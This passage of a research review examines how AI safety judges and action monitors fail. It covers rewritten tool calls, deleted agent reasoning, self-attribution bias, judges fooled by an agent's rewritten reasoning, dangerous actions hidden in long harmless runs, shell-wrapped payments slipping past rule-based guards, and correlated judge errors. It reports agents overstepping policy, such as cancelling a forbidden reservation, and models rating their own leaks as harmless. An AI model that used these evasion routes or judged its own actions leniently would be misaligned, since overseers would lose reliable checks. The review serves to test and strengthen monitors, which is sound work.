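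ToolRosetta also has a prose form, which replaces the call with a sentence. For the banking example, it could be "I will now get the 10 most recent transactions." TS-Guard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo didn't change under this form, though a plain sentence looks even less like JSON than a shell command does. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote these sentences and AI models did most of the checking, so the evidence that they are equivalent to the original calls is weaker than for the other forms. Still, the result suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main problem. TS-Guard may instead associate shell commands with danger, since real ones can delete files or send data to strangers, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

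The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of the call's format from the effect of mentioning a shell. The placebo for both forms added only a Python tool, so some of the extra false positives might come from the mention of a shell alone.

Another possible cause is that ToolRosetta rewrites only the agent's latest action and leaves the earlier ones in JSON. If an agent has been calling a bank's tools directly and suddenly calls one through a shell, a monitor might take the switch as a sign that someone has hijacked the agent. Real coding agents use the shell from the start, so the effect on their runs could be smaller.

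A monitor that passes the ToolRosetta test could still fail on real shell commands, which are often harder to read than ToolRosetta's. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested one tidy style for each form, with the tool's name followed by labelled values. A coding agent may instead chain several commands, store values in variables or have one script write another.

### How far do the results reach?

The figures for Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent need the most caution. Their developers built them to judge plans or longer records of a run, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to convert each step into a format these monitors accept. The monitors also did badly on unaltered calls. In *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), ShieldAgent was right on 65.2% of the AgentDojo steps and AgentDoG on 53.7%. A monitor that allowed everything would have been right on 71%. The large shifts show that these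 monitors are unstable on single steps, but they may be steadier at the task they were built for.

Of the two specialised monitors built for single steps, TS-Guard and StepGuard, only TS-Guard's error rates changed. StepGuard was trained on safe and unsafe actions that share the same context, which may have taught it to judge a call by what it does. But the two monitors also differ in their base models, training data and the way they receive a call, so these two results can't show which difference matters.

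Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran each monitor only once on each form, so a change of a point or two could be random variation, but changes of 21 to 47 points could not. Both researchers work at Kontext, a security company that could benefit from evidence that other developers' monitors are fragile. But they set their protocol before testing the rewritten calls, and they released their code and the result for every step. They also clearly reported that most of the general-purpose monitors were robust to the rewriting.

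### Removing the agent's reasoning

Another ToolRosetta condition keeps the JSON call but deletes the reasoning the agent wrote before it. The monitor then has less information, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily an error. The condition does show how much the monitor relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

For most of the general-purpose monitors, deleting the reasoning flipped more verdicts than changing the format. On AgentDojo, deleting it flipped 8.7% of Llama 4 Maverick's verdicts beyond the placebo rate, compared with 2.6% for the shell form. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 3.4% and 0.6%. The shell form affected TS-Guard more than the missing reasoning did (15.6% compared with 4.4%). Deleting the reasoning did not affect StepGuard on AgentDojo, and ShieldAgent's input format has no place for reasoning.

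Removing the agent's reasoning also moved the monitors' false-positive rates in different directions. Claude's rate fell by 3.2 points, and its recall didn't fall. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the agent's reasoning repeats the attacker's hidden instruction, which makes even a harmless action look suspicious. But the rate rose by 3.6 points for Llama, 5.0 for Nemotron and 11.9 for AgentDoG, perhaps because these monitors need the agent's explanation to connect a harmless call to the user's request.

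Gemini's results on AgentHarm fit the idea that reasoning can reveal what the user wants. Deleting the reasoning didn't reduce Gemini's recall when it could see the request. When the request was missing too, recall fell by 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 8.4), apparently because the reasoning had made up for some of the missing request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran this comparison only on Gemini, so it doesn't explain what the specialised monitors do.

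Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its own monitor so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve something dangerous. When the company tried including those messages and the tools' output, the monitor did worse on real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions.

### Rewording the request instead of the call

A companion study, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), kept the tool calls fixed and changed the user's request. It used the same 1,220 AgentDojo steps, with six kinds of rewording in English plus translations into five languages.

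Rewording the request in English flipped at most 1.4% of verdicts beyond the placebo rate for any general-purpose monitor or for TS-Guard. Translation flipped 3.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts on average, compared with 15.6% for the shell form, so the format of the action affected this monitor much more than the wording of the request.

However, an average can hide a serious failure on one request. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps in runs where a user asked for a hotel recommendation in Paris, but 92% when the same request was written in Turkish.

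Gemini 3.8 Flash was again perfectly stable when the user's request was reworded. But its verdicts on the original steps also stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether, so it could apparently judge these steps from the rest of the transcript. Its stability therefore doesn't show that it can interpret reworded requests, or that it would flag a call that is dangerous only because the user asked for something else.

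### A guard made of rules

Tone and style can't affect a monitor made of fixed rules the way they can affect a language model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a guard in *MetaAct* for agents in text-based environments. A language model analyzes failed and successful runs and proposes rules, which a compiler turns into ordinary code. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, one rule requires the agent to select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure. The rules are meant to prevent failed experiments, so this is not a safety test, but the guard blocks actions as an action monitor does.

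Zhao and colleagues replayed 39 recorded runs containing 715 actions, of which the guard blocked 63. They then reworded the agent's goal without changing its meaning, by paraphrasing it, reordering its clauses, substituting synonyms or adding an irrelevant clause. None of the guard's decisions changed. When they changed the goal's meaning, the guard blocked 22 more actions, so its decisions did depend on the goal.

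Some of this stability is automatic. A rule against repeating an action doesn't use the goal, so rewording the goal can't affect it. The test is more informative for rules that extract something from the goal, such as which objects are relevant, because an unfamiliar synonym could have made them fail.

But Zhao and colleagues reworded the goal but not the action, so their result doesn't show that a rule-based guard would do better than TS-Guard on ToolRosetta. It might do worse. Suppose a rule blocks unauthorised calls to a tool named `send_money`. If the agent puts the same payment inside a shell command, the tool's name becomes `execute_bash` and the rule no longer matches. The guard would let the payment through unless a parser first restored the original call, as ToolRosetta's parser can for its own variants.

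## Which parts of a transcript may be treated as irrelevant to the verdict?

A parser can confirm that a rewritten tool call still does the same thing. Other edits are harder to classify, because whether they matter depends on the policy. A judge that changes its verdict after such an edit may have made a mistake, or may have reasonably treated the edited part as evidence.

### Code that never runs

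Suppose a coding agent writes a script that resizes photos, and a tester adds a block of code that begins with "if (0)", a condition that is never true. The block can't run, so the script does what it did before. If the block contains nothing alarming, a judge that changes its verdict has made an error.

The closest evidence on such edits comes from vulnerability detectors, AI models that read source code and decide whether it has a security flaw. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five small open models for this task. They made seven kinds of harmless edit to each test function, such as adding unreachable code or blank lines, or replacing names with random ones. F1 scores fell by between 3.9 and 7.2 points for models trained to give only a verdict, but mostly by no more than 1.1 points for models trained to reason first.

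The steadier models were not good at detecting flaws, though. As a control, Huang and colleagues also showed the models repaired versions of the flawed functions, for which the verdict should change. In one set-up, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason flagged 69% of the flawed functions and 65% of the repaired ones. The version without reasoning flagged 97% and 94%, so neither could reliably tell a flawed function from its repaired version.

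*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of unused code separately. Its detector first extracts the lines that seem relevant to a flaw and then classifies them. On one set of real functions, adding unused code cut the detector's recall from 95% to 63%, but accuracy rose from 60% to 62% because false alarms fell by about half. On a set of synthetic programs, recall barely changed.

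Removing comments had no effect because the detector discards them before it classifies the code. A safety judge could similarly use a program to remove material that the policy doesn't depend on. Variants that differ only in that material would then become identical inputs, and only random variation could change the verdict. This requires the program to correctly identify what can be removed.

A detector can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 100 small programs before and after harmless edits, such as renaming variables and adding unused code. They left the faulty lines unchanged, checked that every program still compiled, and had two people confirm that its meaning hadn't changed. A model got credit for finding a flaw only if it also named the right cause.

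On average, this stricter F1 score fell by 26.7 points, or by 14.5 when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69 to 23 without that hint and from 96 to 80 with it. Only one of the 20 scores improved, which was Claude Sonnet 4's rise from 51 to 58 with the hint. Its answers showed that it had detected the edits.

On real code, 30.3% of the models' correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. In one example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed the wrong line and called the faulty line "good practice". A developer who trusted that report would probably have left the flaw in place. Counting flipped verdicts doesn't detect such errors, so a tester should also record which step of the transcript the judge blames. If the judge blames different steps in two equivalent variants, its explanations need checking,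 though both may be correct if the transcript contains two violations.

Harmless edits also affect newer models, at least on a harder task. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each model, working as an agent, had to find a flaw in a whole codebase and produce an input that triggers it. Six standard edits cut the average success rate from 32.8% to 26.9%. Adding unused code alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 63.3% to 46.7%.

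These figures are rough. Judging from the percentages, the main test probably had only about ten tasks, each run three times. The researchers also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form, which favours the originals. Finding and triggering a flaw takes many steps, so a judge that only reads a transcript might be less sensitive to unused code.

Zhu and colleagues rewrote code in ways that imitate changes developers often make. Citing the original EMI paper, they describe these rewrites as equivalent "modulo the given tests". They reviewed 63 of the rewrites by hand and found that 58 behaved exactly like the original code. The other five handled missing values differently. In one case, which the tests had not covered, the original program crashed if a name was missing, while the rewritten one used a default name and continued.

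A compiler tester can delete any code that doesn't run on the chosen input. A vulnerability detector has to consider every input, so the deleted code might contain the very flaw it should find. A safety judge may face the same problem, depending on its policy. A function that the agent wrote but never called is irrelevant if the policy covers only what the agent did during the run, but it could be the violation if the policy forbids writing malicious code.

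The safest addition is code that can't run on any input. It should also be unremarkable, because a judge could reasonably treat an unreachable block that deletes backups as suspicious.

### Who appears to have written the action

A chat model receives a conversation as turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. When a model judges its own action, the action can appear in the user's turn, as something to review, or in the assistant's turn, as something the model has just done, but the action has the same effects in both cases.

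*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats on ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In one experiment, a model wrote a fix for a software bug and rated how likely it was to be correct. The project's own tests then showed whether the fix worked.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its fixes in a fresh conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. The ratings rose mainly for the fixes that failed.

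These changes are errors, because a fix passes or fails its tests regardless of who wrote it. Risk ratings should not depend on authorship either. In a simulation where an agent could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code with a security hole when the code appeared as its own work.

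Simply telling the model who had written the code made little difference. On a ten-point scale, average risk ratings stayed within about half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently help.

The bias is usually strongest when the model actually wrote the action. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on fixes written by GPT-5 stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A tester who uses a fixed collection of transcripts, such as R-Judge, could therefore find no flips and wrongly conclude that a model judges its own actions fairly. To test for the bias, the tester should have the model carry out the task and then show it the result in both formats.

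Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can avoid the problem fairly easily by moving the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. They tested simple prompts and models that are now more than a year old, so the size of the effect in long runs by current agents is unknown.

Some policies depend on who takes an action. A shop may let customers delete their own accounts but forbid its AI agent to delete them. If a tester moves a deletion from the assistant's turn to the user's, the judge may reasonably conclude that the customer did it. The tester should therefore state in both versions that the agent deleted the account, so that only the deletion's position in the conversation changes.

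### The agent's stated reasoning

Many agents write down their reasoning before each action. Whether a judge should take this text into account is more disputed.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with 800 recorded runs of agents that used websites for tasks such as shopping and booking rooms. The researchers rewrote the reasoning at each step but kept the actions and screenshots the same. Nine judges, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the agent had completed its task. The paper measures flips in one direction:

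flip rate = Pr(J(τ′) = success, given that J(τ) = failure),

where τ is the original transcript and τ′ is the version with new reasoning.

The rewritten reasoning led the judges to accept more failed runs as successes. Changes of tone had a fairly small effect, typically 5 to 10 percentage points, and false statements about what had happened had a larger effect. The rewriting affected some judges considerably more than others, even when they had done about equally well on the original runs. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

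This flip rate isn't adjusted for random variation. The paper also reports the rise in the share of failed runs that each judge accepted, which is a better guide because random flips should mostly cancel out there.

The argument for ignoring the agent's reasoning is that it can't change what the agent did. An agent that booked the wrong dates failed its task, however confidently it described the booking. If the policy is about actions and their results, a judge that changes its verdict because of the reasoning has made an error. The screenshots in this experiment recorded what happened, so the judges didn't need to rely on the agent's account.

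The argument for considering an agent's stated reasoning is that some policies depend on intent. For example, an agent might delete a colleague's only copy of a contract after writing "this looks like a duplicate" in one version of the transcript and "nobody will notice" in another. Both versions are unsafe under a policy against destroying other people's data. But a policy against knowingly destroying such data may excuse the first as a mistake, in which case the two versions should get different verdicts.

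Even under the second policy, the reasoning is only evidence of intent. *Gaming the Judge* cites earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision. The agent may also claim something that nothing else in the transcript confirms, for example that a manager approved the deletion by phone. The policy should specify whether the agent's word is enough. If it doesn't, two careful judges could disagree, and the tester can't count a changed verdict as an error.

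Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing any of its claims should leave the verdict unchanged, whether or not the policy considers intent. Deleting the reasoning, as ToolRosetta did, is a fair test only if the policy ignores intent and the reasoning contains no other fact that the judge needs. If the policy does consider intent, changing the stated purpose from an honest mistake to a deliberate act should change the verdict, so that edit can serve as a must-change control.

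### Harmless activity around the action

A tester can also leave the important action alone and add harmless steps before or after it. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines a test of this kind, in which a judge compares an agent's transcript with a copy that has redundant steps added at the end. The test measures how often the judge prefers the longer version. The paper reports no results for transcripts, only for ordinary text replies that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared with padded copies. The model preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%).

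KC treats the padded version as worse, which makes sense for a judge of quality, since repeated steps waste time. But a safety judge should give the same verdict whether an agent looks up the shop's opening hours once or five times, because the extra lookups don't break the refund policy.

However, the added steps must be harmless when repeated. Repeating a refund, for example, pays the customer twice, so a tester who copies steps without checking what they do may create a real violation.

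Researchers have also found that monitors miss dangerous actions more often when the actions are surrounded by very long records of harmless work. If the policy forbids the action outright, such a miss is an error, because no amount of harmless work makes the action acceptable. But the added material must not change what the action means, as a message from the user approving it might.

### Writing down what the policy depends on

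The tester can decide whether most parts of a transcript are relevant to the verdict before running the judge. For each clause of the policy, the tester lists the facts that could change whether the agent complied, and notes where the transcript records them. Equivalent variants must leave these facts unchanged.

The table applies this rule to three policies about deleting files. Each entry shows whether changing that part of the transcript could change the correct verdict.

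| Part of the transcript | The agent must not delete files unless the user asked it to | The agent must not knowingly delete files the user wants to keep | The agent must never write code that deletes files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | yes | yes | no |
| Code the agent wrote but never ran | no | only if it shows intent | yes |
| The turn in which the action appears, if the text names the agent as the actor | no | no | no |
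| The agent's reasoning | no | yes | no |
| A file listing the agent read earlier | no | yes, if it shows what the agent knew | no |

The tester needs to decide separately for each policy which parts are irrelevant. For example, a file listing added as padding can change the verdict, even though reading it changes nothing on the computer. If the list shows that the contract has no other copy, the agent can no longer claim that it thought it was deleting a duplicate.

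Two people should independently list what each clause of the policy depends on. Where they disagree, the tester should leave that part of the transcript unchanged or ask whoever wrote the policy. The list should stay fixed once the judge has run. Otherwise the tester could excuse any change of verdict by deciding afterwards that the edited detail mattered, or count a reasonable change as an error by deciding that it didn't. If the judge's explanation mentions a relevant fact that both people missed, the tester should discard the affected variants, correct the list, and test the judge again on new variants.

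## Can disagreement between judges stand in for a correct answer?

Testing one judge on equivalent variants can't expose an error it makes on every variant. If the judge wrongly accepts refunds paid before the eligibility check, it will return SAFE whatever the order number. A second judge that gets the case right would expose the error by disagreeing, without anyone having to build a variant.

### What a disagreement proves

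When two judges give opposite verdicts on a case that the policy settles, exactly one of them is wrong. A person still has to find out which one, but can start with the transcripts where the judges disagree.

The disagreement rate also puts a lower limit on the error rate. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two judges' error rates, d the share of transcripts on which they disagree, and b the share on which both are wrong. A disagreement contains one error and a shared mistake contains two, so

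e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b.

The average error rate is therefore at least d/2. A tester can measure d without labels, but not b.

In Weng and colleagues' study of reworded policies, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of transcripts under the original wording. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash agreed least, giving different verdicts on about 37%. If every transcript had one correct verdict under the policy, at least one of the two would be wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate would be at least 18%. The true minimum is probably lower, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous transcripts.

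In *Style Over Substance*, all eight judges agreed on 55.5% of the replies before any wrapper was added. But one of the eight is the simple keyword matcher, which agreed with GPT-4o-mini under its stricter prompt on 59.9%. All eight judges can't agree more often than any two of them do, so the matcher may account for most of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, agreed on 94.2%.

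### An AI judge against a simple check

The second opinion can also come from ordinary code. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared AI judges with rule-based checks on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of a simulated airline and shop. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 90 tasks repeatedly, with and without extra safeguards, which produced 2,160 runs. Im scored every run in four ways:

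- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compared the final database and the required actions with an answer prepared in advance.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript and returned pass or fail.
- The same judge read the transcript together with the company's policy.
- A "boundary evaluator" compared two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

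In one run, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The AI judge passed the run, but native scoring failed it and the boundary evaluator reported a forbidden change.

The AI judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs. A judge that passed every run would have agreed on 53.4%. The AI judge passed 929 runs that native scoring failed, and failed 17 that native scoring passed. The boundary evaluator agreed with the AI judge on 78.2% of runs and with native scoring on 76.1%.

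To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by whether the agent had handled the task correctly, without seeing any of the scores. With the sample weighted to represent all the runs, native scoring matched their labels 82% of the time, the boundary evaluator 77%, and the AI judge 58%. The judge wrongly passed about 40% of all runs. Native scoring wrongly failed 11%, so even a prepared answer was an imperfect standard.

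The methods disagree partly because they use different evidence. Native scoring checks the database, while the judge reads a conversation that may sound fine whatever the agent did. Missing information doesn't explain every disagreement, though. The 120 runs included 11 forbidden changes, and the judge passed all 11 whether or not it was given the policy.

The boundary evaluator caught all 11, but it can't detect whether a change has the right content. It missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the annotators found a wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of those 29, the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The check also needs part of an answer key, because someone has to specify whether each task calls for a change.

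A disagreement can even help reveal a fault in a third component. Native scoring failed another run that the AI judge passed. In that run, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order, and an action monitor that Im had added rejected it five times, repeatedly citing a lack of confirmation that the order was still pending. Im went through the recorded events and found that the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, but the monitor received only the first 800 characters.

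### Comparing versions of a judge

A company that replaces its judge with a newer model can run both on the same transcripts and review only those where the two disagree. Im's 120 labelled runs, with each judge reading the full transcript, show what such a review might find.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
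| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6-sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

If GPT-5.6-sol replaced GPT-4.1 mini, it would catch four more forbidden changes but fail ten more correct runs. With the policy, GPT-5.6-sol caught every forbidden change but failed most of the correct runs. A company that trusted GPT-5.6-sol in every disagreement would therefore often be wrong.

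Some of those 40 failures may be defensible. The annotators had trouble agreeing on policy compliance, and settled on counting a run as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A judge that applied the written policy to every step could reasonably be stricter.

Comparing versions of a judge also requires a noise floor, which is how often the same judge disagrees with itself when it repeats a task. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave three judges 100 software fixes that they had already judged days earlier. With the same model names and prompts, the judges repeated their earlier verdicts on only 86 to 91 of the 100. Some providers may have changed their models in the meantime, or the differences may be random. Either way, a new version that disagrees with the old one on 10% of transcripts may not be meaningfully different.

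### When the agent changes and the judge doesn't

Li mainly asked whether a fixed judge makes the same errors on every agent. The main data came from 35 public configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that can run on different models. Each configuration tried to fix 250 reported problems in real software, and the software's own tests showed whether each fix worked. GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged each fix from the problem report and the changed code. They graded success, not safety, so accepting a failed fix is the equivalent of missing harm.

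GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2% to 69% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the range was 7.5% to 95%. On the same problems, all three judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands.

Stronger agents' failures may look more convincing, but Li's data don't establish the cause. Showing the judges the agent's own closing message didn't make them accept more failures on average. Some of the tests were also questionable. Another model, GPT-5.5, disputed 23% of a sample of failures that most judges had accepted. But it didn't dispute stronger agents' failures more often, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

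A developer who uses a fixed judge to compare two versions of an agent can therefore mistake a change in the judge's errors for progress. For one pair of versions, the success rate changed by −0.4 points according to the tests (95% confidence interval −5.2 to 4.4), but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol. Comparing those two judges with each other would not have revealed the problem.

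Li also found a case where a judge reversed the result. On an earlier version of tau2-bench, the benchmark's scoring put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put it 17.8 points ahead. The retail policy says that an agent shouldn't call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The benchmark checks only the final database, so the judge may have been right about the policy. The benchmark and the judge measured different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either made a mistake.

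Labels from the old agent may not correct the problem. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of the old agent's successes and f of its failures. If it accepts a share q of the new agent's work, the usual correction estimates the new agent's success rate as

(q − f) ÷ (s − f).

This correction works only if s and f are the same for the new agent. In Li's coding data, s − f was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied any error by about three to five. Applying the correction raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 points to 19.5. Rerunning the judge on old labelled transcripts wouldn't show whether s and f differ for the new agent, because those transcripts don't include its work.

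### What low overlap means for a panel

Weng and colleagues reworded the policy and recorded the transcripts on which each judge's verdict flipped. They measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of transcripts on which both flipped by the number on which at least one did. The overlap was below 0.20 for every pair and below 0.05 for two pairs. Because the judges mostly flipped on different transcripts, they suggest that a panel of different judges could reduce unreasonable flips, since the panel's verdict changes only if the majority verdict does.

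The low overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judges flip independently. If two judges each flip on a random 10% of transcripts, both will flip on 1% and at least one on 19%, so their overlap will be about 0.05. At these flip rates, an overlap near 0.20 would be well above chance.

A panel also gains less when its members start out divided. According to Weng and colleagues' agreement figures, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 split two to one on about a fifth of the transcripts. Suppose each judge independently flips on 8% of transcripts. A unanimous panel then flips 1.8% of the time, but a divided panel flips 14% of the time, because a change by either judge in the majority is usually enough to reverse the verdict. The overall rate is about 4.4%, roughly half that of one judge. The gain is smaller if flips are more common on the transcripts that divide the panel,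 as seems likely.

In Li's results, whether combining judges helped depended on the direction of their errors. On the airline and retail conversations, four judges had biases that partly cancelled out. Requiring three of the four to accept a conversation brought the estimated gap between the two agents to within 2.7 points of the benchmark's figure for airline and 0.5 for retail. On the software fixes, the judges' biases pointed the same way, and a majority vote of three was off by 4.3 points on average, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges.

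### Errors that judges share

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works well only if the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version went through a million tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than expected. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends the experiment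 against criticism from some supporters of the voting method.

Unrelated compilers sometimes share errors, but rarely enough that Yang and colleagues could rely on the majority result. *The problem with differential testing is that at least one of the compilers must get it right* (2013), a blog post from the makers of the C analysis tool Frama-C, discusses cases where every compiler is wrong, such as multiplications in which rounding the result twice changes the answer.

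AI judges seem to share errors more often than compilers do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set with known answers. The judges were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

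The effect on a majority vote is easy to estimate. If each judge is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

m = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 0.08, this is 1.8%. To add correlation, suppose that on a share ρ of items all three judges behave as one, and that on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then ρ, and the majority is wrong with probability

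ρp + (1 − ρ)m.

With ρ = 0.56, the error rate after voting is 0.045 + 0.008, or 5.3%. Voting still helps, but it removes only about a third of the errors, compared with more than three quarters if the judges' errors were independent. The measured result was slightly worse. The table also includes 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where the correlation was 0.60.

| | Average judge | Majority, independent errors | Majority, correlated errors | Majority, measured |
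|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92% | 98.2% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 79.6% | 74.5% | 68.0% |

On the safety pairs, the majority vote did slightly worse than the average judge. This can happen when two judges make the same mistake and outvote a third that is right, though a gap of three points on 300 pairs could also be due to chance.

Correlated errors reduce the value of unanimous verdicts even more. If three judges each err 8% of the time (p = 0.08) and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 1,500 cases. With an error correlation of 0.56, the same statistical model gives about one in 20. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been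 right 99.99% of the time. The task wasn't about safety and the models are older, but the gap is very large.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right counts as wrong, and their errors look correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among ten judges based on smaller models. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time. For judges that are wrong on only 8% of items, a few bad labels in every hundred could account for much of the overlap in their errors.

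Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among Google's models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection.

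A weaker judge may be a more useful second opinion. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Suppose a tester wants to find the errors of a judge that is right 92% of the time. An equally good judge, with an error correlation of 0.56, would expose about 40% of those errors and disagree with the first judge on 6.5% of items. A judge that is right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.07, would expose about 55%. But it would disagree with the first judge on 35% of items, and the first judge would be wrong in only about one in eight of those disagreements.

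## What can be done with the errors once they are found?

A flip alone rarely shows a developer what to fix. If the variant differs from the original in four ways, any of the four could be responsible. A hundred flips may also share a single cause or each have a different one. Compiler testers shrink each failing program and then sort the failures by cause, and testers of judges can do much the same.

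### Shrinking a flip

The usual method for shrinking a failing input is delta debugging, which removes pieces as long as the failure remains. Le and colleagues' tools did this with compiler test programs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to shorten prompts, and credits the method's best-known algorithm, ddmin, to Zeller and Hildebrandt.

When testing a judge, shrinking the list of edits is safer than shrinking the transcript. Deleting steps from the refund transcript could remove the eligibility check, which would change the correct verdict. Undoing an edit only makes the variant more like the original, so the correct verdict should stay the same, provided the edits don't depend on each other.

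Suppose a judge returns SAFE for the refund transcript and UNSAFE for a variant with four edits. Edit A renumbers the order, B adds the lookup of the shop's opening hours, C writes the refund as a shell command, and D changes the customer's name. The tester tries smaller sets of edits:

| Edits kept | Verdict | What the tester does next |
|---|---|---|
| C, D | SAFE | tries the other half |
| A, B | SAFE | starts removing one edit at a time |
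| B, C, D | UNSAFE | drops A for good |
| B, D | SAFE | puts C back |
| B, C | UNSAFE | drops D for good |
| C | SAFE | puts B back |
| B | SAFE | puts C back and stops |

The flip occurs only when edits B and C are both present. Testers call this pair 1-minimal because undoing either edit makes the flip disappear. Testing each edit separately would not have revealed the flip.

Random variation can cause errors in this search. If each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong verdict, the chance of at least one wrong verdict in seven tests is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Running each test five times and taking the majority verdict reduces that chance to about 6%, but requires 35 runs.

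*DDOR* applies delta debugging to models that refuse harmless requests. It deletes sentences and then words until removing any remaining word would end the refusal. For example, it shrinks "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the single word "kill". Across six models, including GPT-5, this took an average of 14 calls to the model per request.

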